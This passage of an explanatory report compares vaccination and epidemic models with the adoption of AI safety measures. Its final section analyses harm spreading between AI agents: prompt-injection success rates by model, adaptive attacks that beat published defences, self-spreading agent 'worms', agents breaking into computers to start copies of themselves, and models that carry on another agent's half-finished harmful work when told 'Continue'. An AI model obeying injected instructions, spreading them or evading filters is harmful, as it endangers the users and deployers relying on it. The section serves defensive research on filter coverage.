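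Decoupling matters for the security model because a firm's best choice depends on what its partners have actually done. If one firm's policy exists only on paper, a partner that relies on it could spend money on precautions and still be exposed to the same harm as before.

#### Partial and reversible adoption

Companies can adopt a safety measure in part. A developer might filter requests in English but not in Swahili, or monitor its public chatbot but not the version it sells to other businesses.

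Organisations can also reverse their decisions, as developers did when they weakened their promises to pause. This lets a company try a filter for a month and remove it if it blocks too many legitimate requests. A person cannot undo a vaccination, so they have more reason to wait for other people's experience. A company that refuses even a short trial of a cheap measure therefore has a weaker excuse than a person who is nervous about an injection.

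Competition can also erode a commitment gradually. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulates an economy of AI agents that grow crops, trade them and make beer. Each agent follows written principles, which in the simplest case include giving at least half of its beer to humans. Whatever it keeps helps it expand. After each round, the agents revise their principles based on the results, and these revisions can weaken the promise to humans or replace it with advice about farming. Chassang compares this to companies whose rules still contain public-spirited language while competition rewards profit and growth.

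The generous agents soon disappeared. Agents that also refused to trade with selfish ones lasted longer but eventually collapsed. Those that did best shared their beer and excluded selfish agents only when enough others were doing the same.

This result complicates the case against safety promises that depend on competitors. A company that keeps an expensive promise while its rivals ignore it may lose its place in the market, and then its promise protects very few people. But the successful agents, once they were numerous enough, also refused to trade with selfish ones, whereas a clause that merely lets a developer relax its safeguards puts no pressure on its rivals. The simulation is also a highly simplified economy of AI agents, so although it shows that conditional promises can last longer, it doesn't show that AI companies' promises will last longer.

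#### Claims that others cannot check

Chassang's agents can read one another's principles before they trade. Companies can read one another's policies but usually can't check whether those policies are followed, and this uncertainty can itself stop a company from adopting a measure.

In the two-firm example, suppose precautions cost 180 and a firm puts the probability that the other has really invested at *x*. Its own precautions are worth 200 if the other has invested and 160 if it hasn't, for an average of 160 + 40*x*, so it should invest only if *x* is above one half. If experience has taught the firm that most announcements of investment are empty, it will hold back even when its partner is telling the truth. An honest firm therefore has a reason to welcome independent inspection, since it can't otherwise show its partners that it has invested.

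#### Unequal organisations

In the simplest security model, identical firms all end up making the same choice. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extend this model to firms that differ and give the conditions for "tipping", in which some firms' decisions lead the rest to follow.

Suppose three firms face a risk that spreads like a computer virus, with the same values of *p*, *q* and *L* as before. A firm will pay up to 128 for precautions if neither of the others is protected, 160 if one is, and 200 if both are. Precautions cost the first firm 120, the second 150 and the third 190. The first firm invests even if the others don't, which makes investment worthwhile for the second and then for the third. If the first firm's cost were 140, all three could remain unprotected, but subsidising that firm by slightly more than 12 would lead all three to invest.

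However, the most influential organisation may not have the strongest reason to act. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review of mathematical models, describes a network in which people get vaccinated when they have enough infected neighbours. In its example, each infected neighbour has a 20% chance of passing on the disease, and vaccination counts as 70% as bad as infection, so a person needs at least six infected neighbours before vaccination is worthwhile. The best-connected people are the most likely to have that many, so they tend to get vaccinated. This helps to contain the epidemic because they would also have infected the most others.

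An AI organisation's exposure to harm may not match the harm it can pass on. A large developer supplies models to thousands of companies but receives little from most of them. It can pass on far more harm than it is likely to receive, so its own exposure is a poor guide to how careful it should be.

### What people and organisations have in common

Trust affects both kinds of decision. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* finds that free-riding is a motive for avoiding vaccination, but that trust, social norms, misinformation and legal requirements also affect what people do. Warne and colleagues note that a vaccine can prevent severe illness while doing little to stop transmission, and that people may lose confidence in it as cases keep rising. A safety measure that prevents the worst AI incidents but leaves many minor ones could lose support in the same way. Its advocates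 would be wise to say beforehand which incidents it should prevent.

Social norms also influence both organisations and people, though they do not always favour caution. *Statistical physics of vaccination* describes a model in which people are reluctant to differ from most of their neighbours. This reluctance raises coverage when vaccination is a small burden, but coverage collapses once the burden passes a critical level. An industry norm might likewise spread an easy measure, such as publishing a model card, while making it easier for everyone to neglect a burdensome one.

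The best kind of help also depends on how closely people copy others. The same review compares giving free vaccines to some people with giving everyone a discount. Free vaccines raise coverage more when people imitate successful neighbours, because the recipients act as role models, while the discount works better when people calculate their own advantage. Organisations do some of both, so a government can't assume that companies will respond to a subsidy purely by calculating their own advantage.

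People and organisations can also wait for someone else to go first, or for the danger to become obvious. Molina and Earn model people who can be vaccinated against smallpox now or wait until an outbreak. Up to a point, a stronger emergency vaccination campaign doesn't reduce expected deaths, because more people rely on it and fewer get vaccinated in advance. If the campaign starts late, even a much larger one may not help.

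AI companies could make the same mistake if they expect to fix problems quickly after an incident. A developer that can repair its systems in days has less reason to delay a launch for further tests, but a quick repair doesn't help people whose data thieves have already copied. The case for leaving fixes until after an incident is strongest when the first incident is likely to be small and the company can reverse its effects.

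## What do epidemic models predict when uptake is low and controls are lifted?

The vaccination game predicts how many people will take a vaccine. Epidemic models start from a given level of vaccination and calculate how far the disease will spread. They also include restrictions on contact, so researchers can use them to estimate what happens when a government lifts those restrictions before enough people are immune.

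### The compartment model

A compartment model sorts a population into groups and sets the rate at which people move between them. The simplest version has three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. Let *S* and *I* be the numbers of susceptible and infected people, and *N* the total population.

An infected person would infect *β* others a day if everyone they met were susceptible. Since only a share *S*/*N* is susceptible, all the infected people together cause *βSI*/*N* new infections a day. If a share *γ* of them recovers each day, the number of infected people changes daily by

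*βSI*/*N* − *γI*.

An infection lasts 1/*γ* days on average, so when nobody is immune, each infected person infects *β*/*γ* others in total. This is the reproduction number, *R*. If each infected person infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, *R* is 3. As people become immune, the effective reproduction number falls to *R* × *S*/*N*. The epidemic grows while this number is above 1 and shrinks once it is below 1.

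Restrictions reduce contact between people, which lowers *β* and therefore *R*. Vaccines lower *S*. The effective reproduction number depends on the product of *β* and *S*, so tighter restrictions can make up for less vaccination, and vice versa.

Let *c* be a vaccine's coverage and *e* its efficacy against infection. The susceptible share is then 1 − *ce*, and the epidemic shrinks if *R*(1 − *ce*) is below 1. The coverage needed is therefore

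*c* = (1 − 1/*R*)/*e*.

With an *R* of 3 and a vaccine efficacy of 94%, vaccinating 71% of people would bring the effective reproduction number down to 1. With an efficacy of 63%, the required coverage is 106%, which is impossible. Even if everyone took the weaker vaccine, the effective reproduction number would be 1.11, so some restrictions would have to stay.

### More infections or longer restrictions

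The table applies the simple model to a disease whose *R* is 3 without restrictions. The third column gives the share of the population that catches the disease if the government lifts all restrictions at once. The last column gives the highest *R* that would prevent an epidemic, and a lower figure means that tighter restrictions are needed.

| Immune at the start | Effective reproduction number after lifting | Population infected | Highest safe *R* |
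|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9 | Almost none | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 29% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 44% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 58% | 1.4 |

In the earlier example of ten AI companies, each percentage point of coverage prevented the same amount of harm, but in this epidemic model the benefit of each point depends on how many people are already immune. Extra immunity prevents very few infections above the herd immunity threshold of 67%. Below that threshold, a fall in immunity from 60% to 50% adds 16 percentage points to the share of people infected, so it also harms people who were never going to take the vaccine.

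The epidemic also overshoots the threshold. If half the population is immune at the start, another 17% of the population must become immune before infections begin to fall, but 29% catch the disease because many people are still infectious when the threshold is reached.

### Lifting restrictions on an ideal schedule

Olivera Mesa and colleagues used a more detailed model of COVID-19, in which people are divided by age and immunity from infection fades after about a year. They estimated hesitancy from a February 2021 survey that asked people in ten European countries how strongly they agreed that they would definitely get a vaccine if they could have one the following week. They assumed that, on average, 98% of those who agreed most strongly would take it, compared with 75%, 50% and 25% of those who gave the three intermediate answers and 2% of those who disagreed most strongly.

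In the main scenario, vaccination starts in January 2021 with the oldest people and takes ten months if uptake is ideal. The government lifts restrictions in ten steps, each of which raises *R*, and takes each step when an ideal campaign would have reached the coverage given by the formula above. With the 94% vaccine and ideal uptake, it can lift all restrictions by the end of the year.

The researchers then kept the same schedule but reduced uptake to the level implied by the survey. Daily deaths at the peak of the first outbreak were 11.5 times as high as with ideal uptake. Over two years, 532 more people per million died, and outbreaks recurred as immunity from infection faded.

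Low uptake caused fewer extra deaths with the weaker vaccine, at 456 per million, partly because the schedule for that vaccine never lifts all the restrictions, and those that remain limit the extra deaths. A better vaccine justifies lifting more restrictions, but the plan then depends more on people taking it.

Vaccinated people also fared worse, because neither vaccine was perfect and these people were exposed to the virus more often. With the better vaccine, their hospital admissions rose by 17% and their deaths by 9%. With the weaker one, admissions rose by 30% and deaths by 27%.

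The researchers also fitted the model to three countries. With the better vaccine, hesitancy multiplied deaths over two years by 1.2 in the United Kingdom, 5.0 in Germany and 6.6 in France. The paper's headline figure of "up to 7.6 times" is the top of the range for France. These ratios are relative to deaths with ideal uptake, so when that baseline is low, a large ratio can mean a fairly small number of deaths. In all three countries, the oldest groups suffered most, despite being the most willing to take the vaccine.

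The death figures assume that the government keeps lifting restrictions on schedule while deaths climb. Olivera Mesa and colleagues also calculated what would happen if it tracked actual uptake and loosened restrictions only as far as was safe. With the better vaccine, it would have to hold *R* below 2.05 instead of letting it return to 3. By the formula, this corresponds to coverage of about 55% of the whole population, compared with 74% in the ideal campaign. The researchers compare the restrictions that would remain, possibly indefinitely, to closing schools and universities or limiting contact between households.

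A real government would probably fall somewhere between these two cases, responding to rising deaths, but late. It could also increase coverage by vaccinating children. When the researchers extended vaccination in the model to children from the age of five, the safe limit for *R* rose to 2.5 and peak deaths under the original schedule fell by 56%. They assumed that children's uptake would match that of hesitant young adults, so the gain didn't depend on persuading more adults to be vaccinated.

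### The timing and extent of lifting

Delays in vaccination can matter even if everyone who hesitates eventually takes the vaccine. In *Integrated vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions based strategies in Ontario, Canada*, Betti, Bragazzi and colleagues (2021) fixed final uptake at 75% and varied when and how fast the province reopened. They expected only about 10% of people to have had the vaccine by March 2021. In their model, reopening from 31 January caused a very large increase in cases. Reopening gradually from 31 March kept the outbreak under control, but reopening quickly from that date outpaced vaccination. Lifting all controls at once on 1 May led to a much smaller rise in cases.

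Reopening in May is probably safer both because of vaccination and because many people have already had the virus, since infections in the model peak before the vaccine has much effect.

A coverage target also depends on what the government means by "lifting" controls. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination as an alternative to non-drug interventions to prevent local resurgence*, modelled a Chinese city about the size of Beijing. They concluded that the city could fully relax its controls at 50.4% coverage, with an *R* of about 2.5 and a vaccine 79% effective. The simple formula gives 76% for the same *R* and effectiveness.

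The gap exists mainly because the city never stops finding and isolating infected people, which takes ten days on average even in the loosest setting. With the researchers' values for transmission and recovery, this isolation reduces *R* to about 1.6 and the coverage needed to about 48%. Pan and colleagues used "safe" to mean no riskier than the strictest testing without a vaccine, which still left a 51% chance of a resurgence. A government that also stopped isolating infected people would need much higher coverage.

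### Refusers who cluster together

The formula assumes that people mix at random, but refusers often have friends and neighbours who also refuse. Suppose 80% of a country has had a perfect vaccine against a disease with an *R* of 3. If refusers are spread evenly across the country, the effective reproduction number is 0.6 and outbreaks die out. Now suppose national coverage is still 80%, but a tenth of the population lives in a community with 20% coverage and has no contact with anyone outside it. The effective reproduction number there is 2.4, and an outbreak would infect about 70% of the community.

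*The effect of opinion clustering on disease outbreaks* (Salathé and Bonhoeffer, 2008) simulates a less extreme version on a computer. *Model 15*, a programming tutorial, rebuilds the simulation step by step. Each of 2,000 people has about ten contacts and starts with a random opinion for or against vaccination. People then switch opinion with a probability equal to the share of their contacts who disagree. Whenever one person switches, another switches the opposite way, so coverage stays the same while people with the same opinion become clustered. Everyone in favour then takes the vaccine, and one of the others catches the disease. An outbreak means at least ten further infections.

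In Salathé and Bonhoeffer's model, when vaccination coverage was above about 80%, a population had herd immunity if its unvaccinated members were scattered, but still had outbreaks if they were clustered. Clustering made the most difference when coverage was close to the level needed for herd immunity under random mixing, which is also when a government is most likely to think it can lift restrictions.

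In *Propagation of epidemics in a polarized society*, Achitouv (2022) found that clustering could raise the effective reproduction number of COVID-19 by about 33% compared with a standard model. That would turn 0.9 into 1.2, so an epidemic expected to shrink would grow instead.

Olivera Mesa and colleagues note that clustering can also limit the damage, because an outbreak may stay largely among refusers if they mostly meet one another. Their model assumes random mixing, so it may underestimate the risk of an outbreak near the threshold and overestimate how far the outbreak would spread.

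### People who relax once vaccination begins

People may see more friends or stop wearing masks because a vaccine has arrived, even before they have had it or the government has lifted restrictions. Gozzi, Bajardi and Perra (2021), in *The importance of non-pharmaceutical interventions during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout*, added this behaviour to a model of six countries. In their model, people relax faster as more of the population is vaccinated and become careful again as deaths rise, and relaxing raises a person's risk of infection by 30%.

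The harm from relaxing depended heavily on the speed of vaccination. In the simulations for Serbia, a campaign that vaccinated 1% of the population a day, oldest first, prevented 84% of deaths if nobody relaxed and 73% if people relaxed readily. At a tenth of that speed, the campaign prevented 40% of deaths if nobody relaxed, but if people relaxed readily, 67% more people died than in a simulation with no vaccine and no relaxation.

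This extreme result comes partly from the starting conditions. *R* is 1.15 and a tenth of people are already immune, so the effective reproduction number is only 1.04. If everyone relaxed, it would rise to about 1.35, and a slow campaign could not offset the increase in time.

Gozzi and colleagues had no data to test the behaviour they assumed. Li, Gozzi and Perra (2025), in *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months*, later compared five models against weekly deaths in British Columbia, Lombardy, London and São Paulo. Four of the models included different versions of behavioural relaxation, and one left it out.

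Including relaxation improved the fit by 2% to 10% in three regions and made it worse in British Columbia. When added complexity was penalized, the model without relaxation did best in all four regions on one standard measure and in three on another. The models with relaxation usually fitted the data best when fewer than 20% of people had relaxed.

These results make the worst simulations look unlikely, but they don't show that people stayed careful. All five models use data on people's movements to estimate contact, so the simplest model may already include some relaxation. Relaxation among young people could also have caused many infections but few deaths. A survey in 16 European countries found that vaccinated people had 1.31 times as many contacts as unvaccinated people, but French surveys found little sign of systematic relaxation.

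Li and colleagues also used the simplest model to estimate how many deaths vaccines and reduced contact had each prevented. They ran it once without vaccines and once with contact at normal levels. The table gives the middle estimates up to July 2021, or October 2021 for São Paulo.

| Region | Deaths prevented by vaccines | Deaths prevented by reduced contact |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 10% | 88% |
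| Lombardy | 16% | 67% |
| London | 1% | 70% |
| São Paulo | 51% | 35% |

In three of the four regions, reduced contact prevented far more deaths than vaccines did during the first months. São Paulo had the smallest reduction in contact and ended the period with the highest vaccination coverage, at 78%. These figures don't isolate the effect of lifting restrictions early, because the simulations for British Columbia and Lombardy begin weeks before vaccination did, and because the figures include the effect of contact that people avoided by choice.

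### Where the assumptions failed

Olivera Mesa and colleagues assumed that uptake would match people's survey answers, but intentions can change. In a June 2021 survey in Hong Kong, 57% of participants were hesitant about a COVID-19 vaccine or opposed to it. Yet 64% of the population had taken two doses by January 2022, and 89% by the end of July, according to *Real-world COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against the Omicron BA.2 variant*. A survey taken early in a campaign may therefore overestimate the final shortfall, but the danger it points to can still be real if the government lifts restrictions before people change their minds.

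Vaccine protection also lasts for life in the model, but in reality it faded and people needed boosters. As protection against infection fades, the effective reproduction number rises, even if the number of vaccinated people stays the same. A government that counted only first and second doses would overestimate how far it could safely lift restrictions.

New variants caused the largest error. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves*, estimated a reproduction number of 3.0 at the start of Hong Kong's fourth wave in late 2020, the same value that Olivera Mesa and colleagues used. For the fifth wave, which the Omicron variant caused in early 2022, the estimate was 9.3, with a range of 6.5 to 13.4.

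An *R* of 9.3 would put the herd immunity threshold at 89%. The true threshold was probably higher, because many people had already been vaccinated and the estimate of 9.3 reflects whatever immunity they had. A vaccine that prevented fewer than 89% of infections could not produce herd immunity even if everyone took it. The existing vaccines gave only limited protection against infection with Omicron, though they still prevented many deaths.

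### Hong Kong in early 2022

Hong Kong shows what can happen when restrictions stop containing a disease and many of the people at greatest risk are unvaccinated. Strict border controls, quarantine and distancing had limited the city to 12,649 cases and 213 deaths in 2020 and 2021. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reports 5,906 deaths between 6 January and 21 March 2022.

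By late December, 64% of those eligible had taken two doses, but only 18% of people aged 80 and over had done so. That age group made up less than 6% of the eligible population and 71% of the deaths. Weighting coverage by each group's risk of death would have shown a far larger shortfall.

New Zealand is a useful comparison because, like Hong Kong, it had contained earlier waves and relied mostly on vaccines for immunity. It had given two doses to 95% of people aged 60 and over, compared with 49% in Hong Kong. Infections rose similarly in both places when Omicron arrived, but deaths peaked at 2.1 per million people a day in New Zealand and about 38 in Hong Kong. New Zealand's much lower crowding and differences in vaccines and boosters may have contributed to the gap in deaths, but the similar rise in infections suggests that much of it came from protection against severe illness.

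Smith and colleagues also compared death rates within Hong Kong. Among people aged 60 and over, the rate was 21 times as high for unvaccinated people as for those with at least two doses. This exaggerates the vaccines' effect, because the unvaccinated were older on average. Among people aged 80 and over, the ratio was 6.4.

Even that figure is probably too high. The published rates imply that about 155,000 people aged 80 and over had taken two doses, but only 72,000 had in December. The researchers seem to have used coverage from the end of the wave, which counts people as vaccinated even in the weeks before they took the vaccine. With the December figures, the ratio would be about 1.6. The true value probably lies between 1.6 and the higher figure.

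Hong Kong is an imperfect test of the models because the government tightened restrictions during the wave. Yang and colleagues estimated that all the available measures at full strength would have reduced the reproduction number only to 3.1, so infections would still have grown. The wave peaked in early March without a major change in distancing. *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant, Hong Kong, January–March 2022* attributes the peak to infections, which probably created temporary herd immunity and then overshot the threshold, as in the simple model.

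The earlier success of the restrictions may have made the shortfall worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that two years with little local spread, and a plan to continue containment regardless of vaccination levels, made vaccinating older people less urgent. Singapore planned to continue containment only until it had vaccinated its most vulnerable people, and it had much lower death rates when Omicron arrived.

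Uptake rose once the danger was obvious. Two-dose coverage among people aged 80 and over reached 39% by 21 March, but many got the vaccine too late to be protected at the peak. Models that hold hesitancy constant miss this rise in uptake, and those that let people react to rising deaths can still overestimate protection if they ignore the time a vaccine takes to work.

### China after December 2022

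Mainland China is a more direct test because its government did lift the controls, ending its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. About 90% of the population had been vaccinated by then, but older people were less likely to have had three doses. Forecasts for a sudden reopening had ranged from about 1 million to 2.1 million deaths.

*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* later estimated 1.87 million deaths above the normal number in the first two months, compared with an official count of 60,000. *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023* gave a lower estimate of 1.35 million. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, a systematic review, found national estimates from 0.71 million to 1.87 million and described the methods as varied and uncertain. The forecasts were probably right about the scale of deaths,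 but the estimates are too rough to show which model was best.

*Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* puts China's toll at about 1,000 deaths per million people, compared with 345 in the United States and 144 in the United Kingdom during their worst 52 days of Omicron. Both of those countries had already been through large waves, which killed many vulnerable people and left many survivors with some immunity. China's controls had postponed those infections, so the higher death rate in this wave shows how much protection the controls were still providing when the government lifted them, but not whether China's policy led to more deaths overall.

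## Do epidemic models fit harm that spreads between AI systems?

Epidemic models fit AI best when agents exchange messages or files, because a harmful instruction or habit can pass from one agent to the next. An agent counts as infected if it has taken up the instruction or habit and can pass it on. It recovers when it drops the instruction or habit, or when someone resets the agent. Most AI harm doesn't spread this way, and most of the evidence on harm that does comes from simulations.

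### When an infection among agents dies out

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents asked questions and half answered. The researchers gave one agent an image that caused harmful behaviour. An infected agent could pass the image to its partner when asking a question. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

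An infected questioner infects a healthy partner with probability *β*, and an infected agent recovers in any round with probability *γ*. An infected agent asks the questions half the time, so at first it infects *β*/2 others per round. It stays infected for 1/*γ* rounds on average, which makes the reproduction number *β*/(2*γ*). The infection therefore dies out if the infection rate, *β*, is at most twice the recovery rate, *γ*.

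If *β* is larger than 2*γ*, the infected share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. With *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.1, for example, *R* is 2.5 and the infected share settles at 60%. The infection persists because agents that recover can catch it again.

A large population is not much safer than a small one. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

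The factor of two arises because only the questioner in each pair can infect its partner. When one message reaches many agents at once, the threshold depends on how many of them read it.

### How many readers one infected agent needs

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) models the early stage of an outbreak in such a system. Suppose *k* agents read what an infected agent writes, and each has a probability *p* of following the harmful instruction and passing it on. Each infected agent then infects *R* = *kp* others on average. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread among agents, an idea tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is equivalent to *R* > 1.

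For *p*, Wang and Saxena used published success rates for prompt injection. The lowest was 10.7%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, an infected agent with ten readers causes 1.07 new infections on average. At the 29.6% measured for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, four readers are enough to push *R* above 1.

Even when *R* is above 1, the first infected agent may happen to infect nobody. Let *q* be the chance that the chain it starts eventually dies out. For this to happen, each of its *k* readers must either escape infection, with probability 1 − *p*, or catch the infection and start a chain that also dies out, with probability *pq*. This gives

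*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)*ᵏ*,

where *q* is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. At 10.7%, the chance of a lasting outbreak is 14% with ten readers and 85% with twenty.

These success rates probably overstate *p* for the attacks tested, because an agent can follow a harmful instruction without passing it on. But attackers who tailor their methods succeed more often. Wang and Saxena also cite a 63.3% success rate for adaptive attacks on GPT-5.4, and at that rate two readers would be enough.

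### How many agents need a filter

Deployers can use the same arithmetic to estimate roughly how much protection they need. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the harmful messages that would otherwise infect an agent. The table shows what share of agents must have the filter to bring *R* down to 1, based on the herd immunity formula. The figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real system.

| Readers per agent | *R* at 10.7% per contact | Coverage needed | *R* at 29.6% per contact | Coverage needed |
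|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 7% | 2.96 | 74% |
| 20 | 2.14 | 59% | 5.92 | 92% |
| 40 | 4.28 | 85% | 11.84 | Impossible |
| 80 | 8.56 | 98% | 23.68 | Impossible |
| 100 | 10.70 | Impossible | 29.60 | Impossible |

As agents become more connected, more of them need the filter. With more than about 93 readers, even a filter on every agent would not be enough at the lower infection rate.

Capping the number of readers acts like a distancing rule. Suppose a company caps its agents at 20 readers each and has filters on 60% of them. The effective reproduction number is 2.14 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or 0.98, so outbreaks die out. If the company then lifts the cap and the number of readers doubles to 40, the effective reproduction number rises to 1.97. One infected agent would then have about an 80% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, even with all the filters still in place.

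In the earlier example of ten companies, lifting a control doubled the harm. When harm spreads between AI systems, lifting a control can turn a few isolated infections into an outbreak across the whole system, so low coverage may look harmless until someone lifts the cap.

Making models harder to infect may not compensate for extra connections. Wang and Saxena point out that a tenfold increase in readers cancels out a tenfold drop in the success rate of infection. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the number of readers grows with each new member. If the agents belong to different deployers, a careful company also can't control how many of the other companies' agents have filters.

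### Recovery without lasting immunity

In the simple epidemic model, people who recover are immune. Resetting an AI agent clears the harmful instruction but leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the same message can infect it again.

*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an infection would spread through a large population of AI agents, each of which contacts five others per cycle. In experiments, 40% to 84% of attempted infections succeeded, depending on the AI model, so an infected agent would at first infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per cycle. If operators cleaned up only 5% of infected agents each cycle, about 95% of agents would eventually be infected at any given time, even with the most resistant AI model. At two new infections per infected agent, the number of infected agents would at first triple each cycle, so operators would have to clean up two-thirds of them every cycle just to stop the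 growth.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, add another source of infection, which they call accidental mutation. An agent may start misbehaving on its own during ordinary work, and other agents may then copy it. Their basic reproduction number, *R*, is the number of other agents an infected agent reaches before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the behaviour. Making accidental mutation rarer would reduce the number of possible starting points for an outbreak, but it would not lower *R*.

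Keeping *R* below 1 doesn't prevent all spread either. In the simplest version of their model, the average chain contains 1/(1 − *R*) agents, including the first, which is two agents when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. A deployer that keeps *R* just below 1 could therefore still have damaging incidents.

#### Vaccines for agents

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, extend the epidemic model to include vaccinated agents. They use "vaccine" to mean a defence, such as a rule or a small change to an AI model's weights, against a particular kind of attack. Its protection can fade when a developer retrains the AI model or when attacks change.

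Shen and colleagues' equations are not yet suitable for setting a coverage target. Agents whose protection fades leave the vaccinated group without returning to the susceptible one, so they drop out of the calculation. Vaccinated agents also can't catch the infection, even though Shen and colleagues define efficacy as the probability that the vaccine blocks an infection attempt. They describe their work as a conceptual framework and have not run large-scale experiments on it.

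Unlike people, AI agents may be able to pass a cure to one another. *Cowpox* (2025) tested this by adding up to 16 protected agents to a simulated population, where they passed a cure to the others. If this worked in practice, a few careful deployers could protect many careless ones.

But Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argue that a spreading cure also leads healthy agents to keep retrieving the same material, so their responses become more alike. They propose that each agent instead look for signs of infection in its own memory and remove the cause. In their simulations, this cut the highest cumulative infection rate from over 95% to below 5.47%. This approach also brings back the adoption problem, because every agent must run the check itself.

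### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

The threshold calculations assume that infected agents act independently and that conditions stay roughly constant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists several ways real systems break these assumptions. Agents may share computer services or have related login credentials, connections between them change, and defenders respond to what they see.

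#### Copies that fail together

AI agents may run identical models behind identical filters, whereas people given the same vaccine still have different immune systems. A filter that blocks 90% of attacks in tests might miss the same 10% every time. If an attacker finds one of those, it may get past every copy of the filter.

In the example with 20 readers and 60% coverage, the effective reproduction number would then rise from 0.98 back to 2.14, as if no agent had a filter. Giving the filter to the remaining 40% of agents would not help. A company would do better to use several filters that fail in different ways.

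Using models from different suppliers may help less than it seems. Wang and Saxena found that 12 of the 15 academic trading-agent designs they studied used models from the GPT-4 family. They also cite a study of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that study, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These were errors on test questions, so they only suggest that models from different companies might also fall for the same attacks.

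#### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a virus, which mutates at random, an attacker can study a filter and look for a way around it. Wang and Saxena cite research in which adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. A deployer that bases its coverage target on last year's attacks could be far below the threshold for new ones, much as governments were when Omicron arrived.

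Shen and colleagues warn that heavy use of agent vaccines may encourage attackers to develop new methods, much as heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. They have not measured this effect. Attackers already have reasons to improve their methods, and widespread protection would also leave fewer easy targets.

Defenders can adapt too, and in some ways they have more control than a health authority. A developer can halt its own models, as OpenAI's control system does in research work, while a government can't pause an entire population, but nobody has that power over copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

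#### A few agents with most of the contacts

The average number of contacts can be misleading if a few agents have far more than the rest. Suppose agents still average 20 contacts, but a tenth of them have 110 each and the others have 10. If the busy agents receive messages as often as they send them, they are more likely both to catch an infection and to pass it on. At 10.7% per contact, *R* rises from 2.14 to about 7.

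A company that chose agents at random would then have to put the 90% filter on about 95% of them. If it started with the agents that have the most contacts, covering 37% of all agents would be enough. Requiring every company to protect the same share of its agents would therefore waste effort, provided someone knows which agents have the most contacts.

#### Harm that spreads without infection

Agents can also amplify harm while behaving as their operators intended. Wang and Saxena tested three AI models as traders and found that each sold all its shares in response to a single fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. The agents were all reacting to the same false news, not infecting one another.

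In another simulation, a market was already falling and there was no attacker. Adding 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each agent's sales lowered the price that the others saw, so the harm spread, but no agent carried a harmful instruction that a filter could remove.

None of the 300 simulated runs with the fake headline triggered the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. But automatic trading halts and loss limits outside the AI models removed both the crash and the amplification. For this kind of harm, controls on the market may work better than vaccinating each agent.

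#### Agents that are stronger in groups

In the epidemic models above, one infected agent can start an outbreak. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) consider agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents there. In the case they describe, a small group of these agents would die out but a large one would grow.

Suppose each successful attempt adds 0.5 new agents per existing agent, and defenders remove 10% of the agents in the same period. The population grows if the chance of success is above 20%. If a small group succeeds 10% of the time and a larger group 30% of the time, the small group shrinks and the larger one grows, even though their agents are equally capable individually.

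A developer could therefore test a small group of agents, see that harm doesn't spread, and wrongly conclude that a larger group would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled tests. They call their model a toy theory, and its threshold depends on how quickly agents become more capable by working together, a rate few researchers have measured.

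### What researchers have measured

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested one step in the spread of harm between agents, using 20 scenarios such as handling medical data or releasing software. In each scenario, an agent received an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, or another agent's half-finished harmful work with the instruction "Continue". The table shows the share of cases in which the agent carried out the harmful action.

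| AI model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Half-finished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, modified | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The researchers used a version of Qwen with weakened refusals to write the half-finished work, so its own high scores are unsurprising. The other three models are more informative. They almost never did harm on ordinary tasks, but often continued harm that another agent seemed to have begun. Safety tests that use only ordinary tasks would miss this behavior.

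Each model faced each situation only once per scenario, so the rates are rough. Even if an agent does no harm in 20 ordinary tasks, its true rate of harm could be as high as about 14%. The researchers gave agents the harmful work directly and did not test whether the agents would pass it on, so they could not calculate *R*, which they say must be estimated for each deployment.

Counting contacts may be difficult too, because agents can be connected in ways their operators don't expect. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents. In one, they passed three test messages between two environments that ran separate tasks. An operator who counted only the intended connections would have underestimated the possible spread.

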